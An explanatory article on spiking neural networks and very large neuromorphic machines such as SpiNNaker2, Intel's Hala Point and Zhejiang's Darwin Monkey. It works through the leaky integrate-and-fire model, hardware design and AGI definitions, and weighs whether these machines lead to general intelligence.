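# Can very large spiking neural network machines lead to general intelligence?

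## What is a spiking neural network, and how could one lead to general intelligence?

A spiking neural network is a network of simplified model neurons that keep an internal state over time and communicate by spikes, brief all-or-nothing pulses like the ones nerve cells send one another. The conventional neural networks behind today's language models are less like biology, because their units pass on continuous numbers instead of pulses and have no voltage that builds up or drains away. Neuroscientists use spiking networks to simulate brain tissue, engineers use them in low-power sensors, and several laboratories have built computers that run billions of spiking neurons at once. Some of the builders present these computers as a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the broad mental competence of a person. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what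 a spiking neuron computes, how the hardware differs from the chips that run ordinary AI, and what "a step toward" AGI might mean.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

*Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook on the mathematics of nerve cells by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, describes a typical neuron as having three working parts. The dendrites, which are branching fibres, collect signals from other neurons. The cell body, or soma, combines these signals. The axon, a long fibre, carries the output away. In the cortex of vertebrates, one neuron often sends its output to more than 10,000 others.

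A synapse is the junction between two neurons. At most synapses in the vertebrate brain, the signal crosses a tiny gap chemically. An arriving pulse releases transmitter molecules, which open channels in the receiving cell, and ions flow through these channels and change the cell's voltage. Excitatory synapses raise the voltage toward firing, and inhibitory ones lower it. Modellers reduce all this chemistry to one number per synapse, called its weight.

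A spike is a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts (mV) that lasts one or two milliseconds. Every spike from a given neuron has much the same shape, so only the number and timing of spikes can carry information. A single excitatory input spike raises a neuron's voltage by roughly 1 mV, while the firing threshold lies 20 to 30 mV above the resting level. Gerstner and colleagues estimate that a neuron needs about 20 to 50 input spikes within a short window to fire. Fifty input spikes spread evenly over a second would normally not make it fire, because the voltage falls back toward its resting level between them.

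A conventional unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A spiking unit starts from the same weighted sum, as Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021) explain in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*. The sum feeds into the unit's voltage, or membrane potential, which persists from one moment to the next. The unit outputs 1 when the potential crosses a threshold and 0 otherwise. Either kind of unit can be used in the same network layout, so "spiking" describes the units and their signals but doesn't specify the network's architecture.

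### The leaky integrate-and-fire model

Most large spiking networks use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron or a close variant. The idea dates from 1907, when the French physiologist Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and timed the twitch for currents of different strength and duration. He concluded that the nerve behaved roughly like a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor.

The physics is simple enough to follow in full. The cell membrane is a good insulator, so it stores charge like a capacitor (C). It is not a perfect one, so charge also leaks through it, as through a resistor (R). An input current I therefore splits in two: one part, (V − V_rest)/R, leaks out, and the other, C·dV/dt, charges the membrane. The online chapter *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, from the same textbook, multiplies this balance by R and writes τ for the product RC, which gives the standard form:

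τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here V is the membrane potential and V_rest is its resting value. The first term on the right pulls V back toward V_rest, and the second pushes it away. With no input, any displacement from V_rest shrinks to about 37% of its size every τ, which is around 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron.

Modellers add spikes with a separate rule, because the equation does not produce them. When V reaches a threshold V_th, the neuron fires and V jumps to a reset value below the threshold. Many versions then keep the neuron from firing for a few milliseconds, to imitate the refractory period of a real neuron.

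A constant input makes the model easy to solve by hand. Heeger's lecture notes, *Integrate and Fire Model of Spike Generation* (2000), give realistic values: a capacitance of 0.2 nanofarads, a resistance of 50 megohms, a threshold 15 mV above rest and a refractory period of 4 milliseconds. The time constant τ is then 50 megohms × 0.2 nanofarads = 10 milliseconds. Suppose the neuron starts at rest and receives a steady current of 0.6 nanoamperes.

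1. R·I is 30 mV, so without a threshold the voltage would climb toward 30 mV above rest, following 30 × (1 − e^(−t/10)), with t in milliseconds.
2. The threshold, at 15 mV, is exactly halfway up. The voltage gets there when e^(−t/10) = 1/2, which is at t = 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 milliseconds.
3. The neuron fires, resets to rest and stays silent for 4 milliseconds. One full cycle takes 10.9 milliseconds.
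4. A second holds about 91 such cycles, so the neuron fires about 91 times per second.

With θ for the distance from rest to threshold and t_ref for the refractory period, the general formula is rate = 1 / (t_ref + τ·ln[R·I / (R·I − θ)]), as long as R·I exceeds θ. Other currents give these results:

| Input current (nanoamperes) | Level the voltage heads for (mV above rest) | Time to threshold (milliseconds) | Firing rate (spikes per second) |
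|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | never reaches it | 0 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 13.9 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 6.9 | 91 |
| 1.2 | 60 | 2.9 | 145 |
| 3.0 | 150 | 1.1 | 198 |

The neuron's firing rate is zero up to a certain input, then rises and flattens toward a ceiling of 250 spikes per second, set by the refractory period. This curve is an activation function. With a constant input and only the firing rate as output, a spiking neuron does the same job as a conventional unit but takes longer, because counting spikes takes time. Any advantage of a spiking network must therefore come from changing inputs, the timing of single spikes, or the fact that a silent neuron needs no computation.

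The version that machine-learning researchers use shows the timing effect in a few lines. Eshraghian and colleagues chop time into steps and write

U[t] = β·U[t−1] + W·X[t] − θ·S[t−1]

where U is the potential, β the fraction that survives each step, X the input, W its weight, θ the threshold, and S is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it did not. Take β = 0.9, W = 0.5 and θ = 1. Under a constant input of 1 the potential goes 0.5, 0.95, 1.355, and the unit fires on the third step. The reset subtracts 1, the potential continues at 0.72 and then 1.15, and the unit fires again on the fifth. A ReLU unit with the same weight would output 0.5 at every step. Now replace the constant input with three isolated pulses. If they arrive on consecutive steps, the spiking unit fires. If they arrive ten steps apart, the potential peaks at about 0.74 and the unit stays silent. The ReLU unit has no memory of the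 previous pulse and responds to each one identically in both cases. (A conventional network can of course acquire memory in other ways, through feedback connections or by taking in a whole sequence at once.)

The model treats a neuron as a single point with no spatial shape, so it leaves out any processing in the dendrites. *SuperNeuroMAT* (2026), a paper on a simulator for spiking networks, lists other features that the model cannot produce but more elaborate ones can: bursts of spikes, resonance at particular frequencies and the detailed shape of a spike. The model is popular because simulating it takes little computation. Heeger adds that it is too regular. Under steady input it fires at even intervals, whereas neurons in a living cortex fire at highly irregular ones, and adding many noisy inputs only partly fixes this.

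### Hardware built for spikes

Any computer can simulate these equations, including the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run most AI, but GPUs are not well suited to it. A GPU's arithmetic units are separate from its main memory, so weights have to move between them. The computer scientist John Backus named this problem the von Neumann bottleneck in 1978, as Riaz recounts in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (2026). GPUs reduce this problem by fetching a large block of weights once and using it on many inputs together. This works very well for the dense, repetitive multiplications of conventional networks, but much less well for scattered spikes.

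Neuromorphic hardware, whose design borrows from the nervous system, puts memory beside the processors. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes digital designs in which each core stores the weights for its own neurons next to the circuits that use them. Oliver Rhodes, who works on such systems at the University of Manchester, compared this arrangement with the brain in an interview with Scallan (2026), *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*. He said the brain has no separate store to load data from, because the connections between neurons store the data.

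The hardware also computes only when a spike arrives. Rhodes's group puts processors to sleep while no spikes are coming in. In a layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units, a GPU that treats the layer as dense performs a million multiplications per pass, even if most of the inputs are zero. If only 20 inputs spike in a given time step, an event-driven chip looks up 20,000 weights and adds them. It doesn't need to multiply, because a weight times 1 is just the weight. But a spiking network usually needs several time steps to reach one answer, and after 50 steps at that level of activity, the chip has performed a million additions. Event-driven hardware therefore saves work when spikes are rare and the network needs few time steps, but it can lose its advantage altogether when spikes are frequent.

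The remaining difference is the wiring. A chip cannot give every neuron 10,000 private wires, so neurons share a network and send their spikes as addressed packets, called address events. When a neuron fires, its core sends a short packet with the neuron's identifying number. In the simplest scheme the packet contains only this number, because all spikes are treated as the same size and the packet's arrival marks the time. Routers pass the packet to the cores that need it, and each core looks up which of its neurons have a synapse from the sender, and with what weights. An address of 37 bits is enough to give each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain its own number. Neurons can share wires because electronics are much faster than nerve cells. The neuron in the worked example leaves about 11 milliseconds between spikes, during which a digital link can carry packets for many thousands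 of others.

Actual machines follow this recipe loosely. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review of neural computation, groups IBM's TrueNorth chip, which is fully digital and has no on-chip learning, with BrainScaleS-2, which is partly analog and supports on-chip learning. Manchester's SpiNNaker consists of ordinary ARM processor cores joined by a network optimized for spikes. Intel's Loihi 2 allows graded spikes, which carry a magnitude as well as an address, making it somewhat closer to conventional networks.

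The field began with Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology, who in the 1980s designed analog circuits that behaved electrically somewhat like nerve membranes. Early products were small, such as silicon neurons and sensors modelled on the retina and inner ear. In the 2010s, universities and companies moved to large digital chips with up to a million neurons each, and then to machines that filled cabinets with these chips. By 2025, Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab in China had unveiled Darwin Monkey, a machine with billions of artificial neurons (Pereira, 2025, *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer*).

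GPUs remain central to AI. According to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of AI chips, neuromorphic processors are limited on large dense models because the models do not map naturally onto spikes, the software tools are immature, and converting data to and from spikes adds overhead. The survey describes GPUs doing the training and neuromorphic devices running specialized low-power jobs. Riaz also expects the two to be used alongside each other.

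### What counts as general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a usable definition of AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. The paper divides these skills into ten abilities taken from a long-standing theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of a total score. In October 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Those models are now old, and the totals are a poor guide to current ones. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things from experience and retain them. This matters for spiking machines because brains plainly have that ability.

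Researchers disagree with this definition and with one another. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the competing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. The tasks may be everything computable, everything humans can do, or only what is important or economically valuable. OpenAI's definition, for instance, concerns economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and what it has experienced. On this view, a high benchmark score may show only that the developers used enough training data to produce a particular skill. A spiking machine that learned quickly but had few skills so far would do badly on a test of existing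 skills but rather well under Chollet's definition.

Goldfeder and colleagues object to the idea that humans are general. They argue that evolution equipped people for a narrow band of tasks, and that even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is poor at chess by the standard of computers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has replied that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of any of them. Their objection to the word "general" is fair, but it is a weaker objection to using the range of human abilities as a standard, which is the obvious choice for machines that copy the brain.

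Psychologists used "general intelligence" as a technical term long before AI researchers took it up. For psychologists, it means a statistical factor, g, that accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate has made little reference to the psychology literature on g.

For spiking machines, the most important disagreement about how to define general intelligence is whether a system's inner workings count. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing systems on ten cognitive faculties and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults. It considers what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. By that standard, using spikes or having as many neurons as a brain does not count toward general intelligence. Yet the first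 known use of the term AGI, which the paper traces to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, referred to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can also acquire general knowledge and reason with it. A very large spiking machine might meet the complexity criterion, but tests would still have to show that it can acquire general knowledge and reason with it.

Such tests now matter for conventional AI too. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman agreed that "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man specified a definition or a test. It pointed to results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the system must work out the goal itself. GPT-6 Astra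 scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning state between requests. So a conventional system already sets the standard, and a spiking machine that reached general intelligence might not be the first to do so.

### Three senses of "advance"

The claim that spiking machines advance general intelligence can mean three different things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

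In the *machine* sense, the spiking computer itself becomes generally intelligent. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in a position paper that treats changeable synapses, sparse spikes and the linking of several senses as design principles for future AGI. The unsolved challenges they list include combining spiking dynamics with large pre-trained models, and getting a system to learn throughout its life without losing what it learned before. To settle whether a spiking system is generally intelligent, it would not be enough to count its neurons, and the system would have to do well across a broad battery of tests of the kind Hendrycks or Burnell and their colleagues describe.

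In the *hardware* sense, the spiking computer supplies cheaper, more energy-efficient computation for generally intelligent systems, wherever their intelligence comes from. Eshraghian and colleagues describe roughly this aim when they propose combining the proven abilities of conventional networks with the potential efficiency of spiking ones. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites an early example, in which language models running on several Loihi 2 chips used as little as a tenth of the energy of small GPUs for portable devices, with up to four times the throughput. Those models used 16-bit numbers as activations, so their abilities did not come from all-or-nothing spikes. The relevant measures in this sense are cost and energy for the same quality of answer, compared with the best conventional chip available at the time.

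In the *knowledge* sense, the machine yields findings about brains or learning that other people use. Rhodes told Scallan that researchers use neuromorphic systems both to perform AI tasks and to simulate parts of the brain to understand it better. A machine that never performs a useful task could still produce such an advance, and the benefit could appear in a different kind of system. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of how the brain's visual system processes images in stages set a precedent, although they involved no spiking computer. Their work later inspired convolutional networks, the conventional networks that transformed computer vision in the 2010s. Those networks passed on continuous numbers and ran on GPUs.

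## What are the largest spiking machines, and what were they built for?

Four working machines can hold roughly a billion or more spiking neurons: SpiNNaker in Manchester, its successor in Dresden, Intel's Hala Point in New Mexico and Darwin Monkey in Hangzhou. Researchers in Sydney announced a fifth, DeepSouth, in 2023. Manchester's engineers set out to simulate brain tissue, and Intel's wanted to make AI cheaper to run. Of the five groups, only the Zhejiang group, which built Darwin Monkey, names general intelligence as a goal. Builders usually calculate these neuron counts from chip specifications, and most of the networks they describe running are far smaller.

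### SpiNNaker and its successor

SpiNNaker has run with more than a million processor cores since 2018, according to heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud*. It was built to simulate large spiking networks in real time, so that one second of neural activity takes one second of clock time, according to the survey *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). The machine has 18 cores per chip and fills ten racks. Each neuron is just a few stored numbers and a short program on an ARM core, so a neuroscientist can try a different neuron model or learning rule by writing new software instead of waiting for a new chip. More than 60 research groups in 23 countries use the first-generation hardware, according to *SpiNNaker2* (2024) by Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues.

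The second-generation chip came out of the European Union's Human Brain Project, and Christian Mayr of TU Dresden led its development. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 152 cores and can simulate 150,000 neurons, compared with 16,000 for the older chip. TU Dresden launched a machine with 35,000 of these chips in April 2025 (*Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems*, 2025). Mayr named smart cities, autonomous driving and the "tactile internet" (remote control with a sense of touch) as applications. Vogginger (2025), in *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI*, also lists brain simulation and says the machine can simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time.

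The figure of 5 billion neurons is 35,000 chips times 150,000 neurons per chip, which assumes about 1,000 neurons per core. In July 2026, Scholze and colleagues wrote that the software for large-scale use of the Dresden machine was still in development, and they measured all their results on single chips. Their main spiking example recognizes hand gestures filmed by a camera that reports only changes in brightness. It classifies 92% of the test gestures correctly and has 7,859 neurons on 57 cores, or about 138 per core. The researchers set the number of neurons per core by hand, to fit the memory and balance the load. For now, the 5 billion figure describes only the hardware, and a real network may need several times more cores than it implies.

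Smaller SpiNNaker2 machines have gone to other laboratories. The newest is JUBIS at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, which has 656,640 cores, according to *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026). At 152 cores per chip, that is 4,320 chips, enough for about 650 million neurons. The supplier advertises it for solving sparse systems of equations, machine learning and optimization, and Jülich's researchers can use it alongside the centre's JUPITER supercomputer. In November 2025, a United States research programme called THOR adopted a system for 393 million neurons, according to SpiNNcloud (2025), the company that sells the machines.

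Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has a spiking machine for 175 million neurons, named Braunfels. In *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (2025), the laboratory says the machine's purpose is to explore what neuromorphic computing can do for nuclear deterrence. The first work there has been on heat flow and does not involve imitating a brain. The program simulates many particles moving at random through a design, and the places where they gather show where the heat goes. Each particle is a small, separate computation, which suits a machine with 175,000 small processors.

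### The path of one spike

Scholze and colleagues document the SpiNNaker2 chip in enough detail to trace a single spike through it. Suppose the network consists of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and the simulation advances in 1-millisecond steps. Before the run, software on an ordinary computer divides the network among the cores and fills in the routing tables. Each core has 128 kilobytes of its own memory, which holds its program, the state of its neurons and the weights of all the synapses that lead into those neurons.

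1. A timer wakes the cores at the start of a millisecond. Each core adds up the input that has reached its neurons and then updates their potentials.
2. One neuron's potential crosses the threshold. Its core sends out a packet of 40 bits, 32 of which are the neuron's identifying number. The packet contains no list of destinations.
3. The packet crosses the chip to a router at the centre, which compares the number with a table of about 16,000 entries. Each entry is a 32-bit pattern in which any bit can be a wildcard, so one entry can serve a whole block of neurons that send their spikes to the same places.
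4. The matching entry lists the cores on this chip that need the spike, and which of the six links to neighbouring chips should carry it onward. The router sends a copy to each.
5. Routers on the neighbouring chips repeat the lookup. The copies spread like the branches of a tree, so a spike bound for a thousand neurons on a distant chip travels most of the way as one packet.
6. At each destination core, a small circuit adds the number to a queue in memory without disturbing the processor. (On the first SpiNNaker, every arriving spike interrupted the processor.)
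7. At the next tick of the timer, the core takes the number from the queue, looks up which of its neurons have a synapse from that sender, and adds the weight of each synapse to the neuron's input. If this pushes another neuron over its threshold, a new packet leaves. The core then goes back to sleep.

Most of the work is in the last step, because the core may have to look up and add hundreds of weights for one arriving number. Scholze and colleagues measured a maximum of 12 million such additions per second on a core with 1,024 neurons, or about 12 per neuron per millisecond. When too many spikes arrive, the core overruns its millisecond and starts the next step late. Some spikes then count toward the wrong step, and two runs of the same network may differ slightly. In the gesture example, many cores needed close to 2 milliseconds per step at the slower of the chip's two clock speeds, so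 the researchers had to run the network at a third of real time to avoid overruns. The faster clock brought every core under 1 millisecond.

Intel's Loihi 2 uses dedicated circuits for synapses and neurons, while SpiNNaker2 simulates them in software. Sandia owns one machine of each type, both with 1,152 chips. The SpiNNaker2 machine can simulate up to 175 million neurons and the Loihi 2 machine up to 1.15 billion. Part of this gap comes from Intel's finer manufacturing process (7 nanometres, compared with 22), and part comes from SpiNNaker2's greater flexibility. SpiNNaker2 can run almost any program that can be split into small pieces, while Loihi 2 runs only spiking networks and close relatives that use graded spikes.

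### Hala Point

Hala Point is the Loihi 2 machine at Sandia. Intel announced it in April 2024 and says it holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. It is about the size of a microwave oven. Intel says a spiking network that filled it would run 20 times faster than a brain, and a smaller one up to 200 times faster.

Intel presents Hala Point as an answer to the rising computing cost of AI and calls it a research prototype for later commercial systems. It says the machine "is not intended for neuroscience modeling". Intel's most ambitious hope is for language models that learn continuously from new data, which would save the energy now used to retrain them. Sandia wants the machine for science. In Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, Craig Vineyard, who leads the work there, mentions physics codes, device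 design and finer climate models. Vineyard doesn't expect neuromorphic chips to replace ordinary processors everywhere, but suggests they could take over secondary tasks inside a supercomputer.

Intel's own test of its machine used a conventional layered network, adapted to the chip. The network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 units, or about 30 million units in total, and used less than 3% of the machine's neurons. Engineers removed nine in ten of its connections and fed it random noise. The test measured speed and energy use, but not how well the network could perform a task, because it had only noise to process.

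The other demonstration is more interesting biologically. A Sandia team fitted an existing connectome, or wiring map, of a fruit fly's whole brain onto 12 Loihi 2 chips. The map has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The simulation ran more than 100 times faster than those on conventional hardware, with the largest advantage when few neurons were active, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab*.

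But 12 of these chips nominally have room for more than 12 million neurons, and the fly's neurons filled only about 1% of that. The fly took up 12 chips because its connections are irregular and each core has limited memory for the connections into and out of its neurons. If networks as densely connected as the fly's were mapped in the same way across all of Hala Point, the machine would hold 96 fly brains, or about 13 million neurons. A better mapping could fit more, but probably not the 85 times more needed to reach Hala Point's nominal capacity of 1.15 billion.

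Intel does not appear to have replaced Loihi 2. In mid-2026, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, the company's overview of its research in the field, still listed the chip as Intel's latest neuromorphic processor and Hala Point as the largest system.

### Darwin Monkey

Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong, has 15 servers of 64 chips each. Each Darwin 3 chip supports up to 2.35 million neurons and more than 100 million synapses, and can change its weights while it runs. The full machine has over 2 billion neurons and typically draws about 2,000 watts, according to the university's *World’s first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025). Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* reports that it has more than 100 billion synapses. An earlier machine, Darwin Mouse,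 had 120 million neurons in 2020.

The group also placed 64 Darwin 3 chips on a single 12-inch silicon wafer to shorten the connections between them. *DarwinWafer* (2025) presents this design. An operating system divides the machine's neurons and communication links among jobs, and a control mechanism varies the length of the time step to keep a very large network coordinated.

The university describes two kinds of demonstration. One is simulating animal brains "at different neuron scales", from the roundworm *C. elegans* through zebrafish and mice to macaques. The phrase doesn't make clear how complete the larger simulations were. Nobody has a full wiring diagram of a macaque brain, so the modellers must have filled in most of its connections using statistical rules or guesswork.

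The other has drawn more attention. Zhejiang University reports that the machine runs a "DeepSeek brain-inspired large model" that can reason logically, write text and solve mathematical problems. Live Science reports that the underlying model came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose language models are conventional networks. Neither account gives the model's size, its speed, any test scores or the share of the calculation that used spikes. DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model, R1, has 671 billion parameters, several times the number of synapses in Darwin Monkey, so the team presumably used a smaller version.

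If the reports are right, the demonstration is evidence that spiking hardware can run a language model, which is a real engineering result. But it is poor evidence that a brain-like machine has learned to reason, because a language model acquires its abilities in training, and DeepSeek trained its models on GPUs. Finding out whether spiking improved anything would require comparing the converted model with the original on the same questions, and the university has reported no such comparison.

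### DeepSouth and two older designs

Western Sydney University announced DeepSouth in December 2023 in *World first supercomputer capable of brain-scale simulation being built*. It said the machine would perform 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, rivaling the estimated rate in the human brain. Hala Point's specifications list a higher number, 380 trillion synapses processed per second, though the two groups may count differently. André van Schaik, who directs the DeepSouth project, wanted the machine mainly for neuroscience. He argued that progress in understanding how brains compute is slow because nobody can simulate brain-like networks at full scale, and that ordinary processors are too slow and power-hungry to do so.

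DeepSouth's designers chose field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), commercial chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after purchase. This saves the tens of millions of dollars a custom chip costs and lets them update the machine with new neuron models or better FPGAs. According to an Intel brief on the Western Sydney design, the FPGAs can use their host computers' memory to simulate a network the size of a human brain, but the simulation then runs slower than real time.

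The university aimed to have DeepSouth working by April 2024. More than two years later, there seems to be no public report that it works, so for now it counts as a planned machine.

IBM's TrueNorth, after which DeepSouth is partly named, started the competition to build large spiking machines. *Darwin3* (2023), the paper on Zhejiang's chip, describes it as a chip with a million neurons that draws 65 milliwatts. That is still impressively low, but users had to train a network elsewhere and copy in the weights. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University, uses analog neurons whose voltages physically rise and leak. Because the components are tiny, this happens much faster than in a living cell, so researchers can run long learning experiments in a short time. Each analog neuron needs its own space on the chip, while digital designs can share the same space among many neurons, so BrainScaleS has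 never competed on size.

### Synapses per neuron

The table gives the machines' capacities. The power figures for the SpiNNaker family are the power range of one chip multiplied by the number of chips, so they leave out external memory and cooling. DeepSouth is missing because its announcement gives no neuron count.

| Machine | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
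| SpiNNaker, Manchester | about 56,000 | about 0.9 billion | depends on software | varies | 20,000 to 56,000 |
| SpiNNaker2, Dresden | 35,000 | up to 5 billion | depends on software | varies | 8,000 to 77,000 |
| JUBIS, Jülich | 4,320 | about 0.65 billion | depends on software | varies | 1,000 to 9,500 |
| Hala Point | 1,152 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | up to 2,600 |
| Darwin Monkey | 960 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | about 2,000 |

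A neuron in the human cortex has about 5,000 synapses on a cautious estimate, and some estimates are twice that. A fruit fly's brain has 50 million synapses for 140,000 neurons, or about 360 per neuron. At full capacity, Hala Point and Darwin Monkey are therefore much more thinly connected than a fruit fly's brain.

This matters because a network stores what it has learned in its weights. It also undermines the animal comparisons made for these machines. Intel likens Hala Point's neuron capacity to an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, and Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey's neuron count approaches a macaque's. Both statements are explicitly about neurons only, but readers can easily take "owl-sized" and "macaque-sized" to mean more. If every neuron had 5,000 synapses, Hala Point's 128 billion synapses would be enough for about 26 million neurons, and Darwin Monkey's 100 billion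 for about 20 million. Brad Aimone of Sandia puts the smallest mammal brains at tens of millions of neurons, so a shrew would be a fairer comparison than a monkey.

The macaque comparison is loose even as a count of neurons. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved brain tissue, counted the stained nuclei, and reported in 2007 that a rhesus macaque has about 6.4 billion neurons, about 1.7 billion of them in the cortex. Darwin Monkey has about a third as many neurons as the whole brain and somewhat more than the cortex. Comparing it to the macaque cortex would be accurate for neurons, but off by a factor of about 85 for synapses if macaque neurons have as many as human ones.

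Some artificial networks reuse a small set of weights, as when an image-recognition network applies one edge detector across a whole picture. This lets a machine store one weight for many synapses. But brains can't share weights this way, and neither can a simulation that copies a brain's wiring.

The Dresden machine is an exception, because each of its chips also has 2 gigabytes of external memory. At present the spiking software doesn't use it and keeps all weights in the cores' own memory. A weight takes 2 bytes, so a core with 1,000 neurons could store at most about 65 synapses for each, even if nothing else needed the space. Once the software can use the external memory, each neuron could have more than 6,000 synapses, which is comparable to the cortex.

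Speed then becomes the constraint. A core that performs 12 million additions per second for 1,024 neurons could serve 5,000 synapses per neuron only if the average input fired no more than about twice a second, and fetching weights from external memory would probably slow it further. Cortical neurons may well fire that slowly on average, so a dense simulation at Dresden is conceivable, but it would have little spare capacity for bursts of activity.

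### Which builders aim at general intelligence

Zhejiang University lists three uses for Darwin Monkey: a more efficient engine for AI, a tool for brain research, and "a stepping stone toward Artificial General Intelligence". The third is the most ambitious, and the university gives one sentence of reasoning for it: the machine could speed the way to human-like AI by emulating the brain's reasoning processes while working faster than a brain. Emulating those processes, which is harder than working faster, requires understanding them well enough to copy them. Oliver Rhodes, the Manchester researcher, told Scallan that a lot about the brain "still isn't understood", so using it as a blueprint is not trivial.

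In 2019, Pei and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University in China, had made a more developed case in the *Nature* paper *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*. They argued that research toward general intelligence follows two routes, one from computer science and one from neuroscience, and that the two need incompatible hardware. They said a chip that could run networks from both routes, and pass signals between them, would let researchers combine the strengths of each.

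In a demonstration, one Tianjic chip controlled a riderless bicycle. It ran several networks of different kinds at once to keep the bicycle upright, follow a person, avoid obstacles and obey spoken commands. The networks were integrated well, but the skills were narrow and the designers had chosen them in advance. The chip had only about 40,000 neurons, and the Tianjic paper, which is the most explicit about general intelligence, did not base its case on size.

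The American builders promise less. Intel doesn't mention general intelligence in its announcement of Hala Point, and it measures success by energy, speed and the ability to keep learning. Sandia talks about physics. Aimone comes closest to the idea that size brings intelligence, remarking that in both real brains and today's AI, "Bigger is far better." But he concluded only that a billion neurons would let researchers invent algorithms that may be more efficient and smarter than existing ones. At Dresden and Sydney, too, the stated aims are better AI applications and a better understanding of the brain.

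Fewer of the people who build very large spiking machines back the claim that these machines lead to general intelligence than press coverage suggests. The claim could still be true, since companies and weapons laboratories have reasons to promise only what they can deliver, while university press offices have reasons to promise more. But nobody has yet used one of these machines for a research programme designed to produce general intelligence, with milestones by which outsiders could judge it.

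### The move to hybrid machines

Several of these projects have moved away from spikes, SpiNNaker2 most clearly. Hector Gonzalez, who runs SpiNNcloud, the TU Dresden spinout that sells the chip, told The Next Platform in *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* that the chip is not limited to spiking neurons. Each core has a circuit for the matrix multiplications used in conventional networks, and a packet can carry up to 128 bits of data along with the sender's number. Users can therefore mix the two kinds of network or build something in between.

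Dresden's researchers favour one such in-between design. It starts from the gated recurrent unit, a conventional unit with memory, and adds a threshold. The unit updates a continuous internal value at every step but sends a message only when that value crosses the threshold. Most units are silent most of the time, as in a spiking network, but their messages are ordinary numbers. The group has run a small language model built this way on SpiNNaker2. It used much less energy than a GPU but took eight times as long.

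Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues give a historical argument for trying such designs. GPUs suit dense networks, so researchers improved dense networks, which brought more money into GPUs. On this account, the success of today's AI doesn't prove that dense networks are best, because sparse ones never had equally good hardware. That seems plausible, but people could make the same argument for any alternative that has failed to catch on, so proponents of sparse networks still need results.

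SpiNNaker2 is much slower than a GPU on ordinary dense networks. Scholze and colleagues timed a large matrix multiplication of the kind found in language models. It took 24.5 milliseconds on one SpiNNaker2 chip and 0.034 milliseconds on Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that is far larger and uses far more power. SpiNNaker2 spent most of that time moving numbers to and from external memory. The researchers expect greater gains from networks in which most units are idle.

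The company has now built its business around that expectation. In October 2026, SpiNNcloud announced the Jülich installation and renamed itself Sparxity (2026). Evertiq's *Sparxity closes Series A, bringing total funding to $90 million* (2026) reports that a month later the company had raised $90 million in total, made more than 70,000 chips and deployed 12 racks. It is designing its next chip to run very sparse AI models, and hopes to run them up to 44 times faster.

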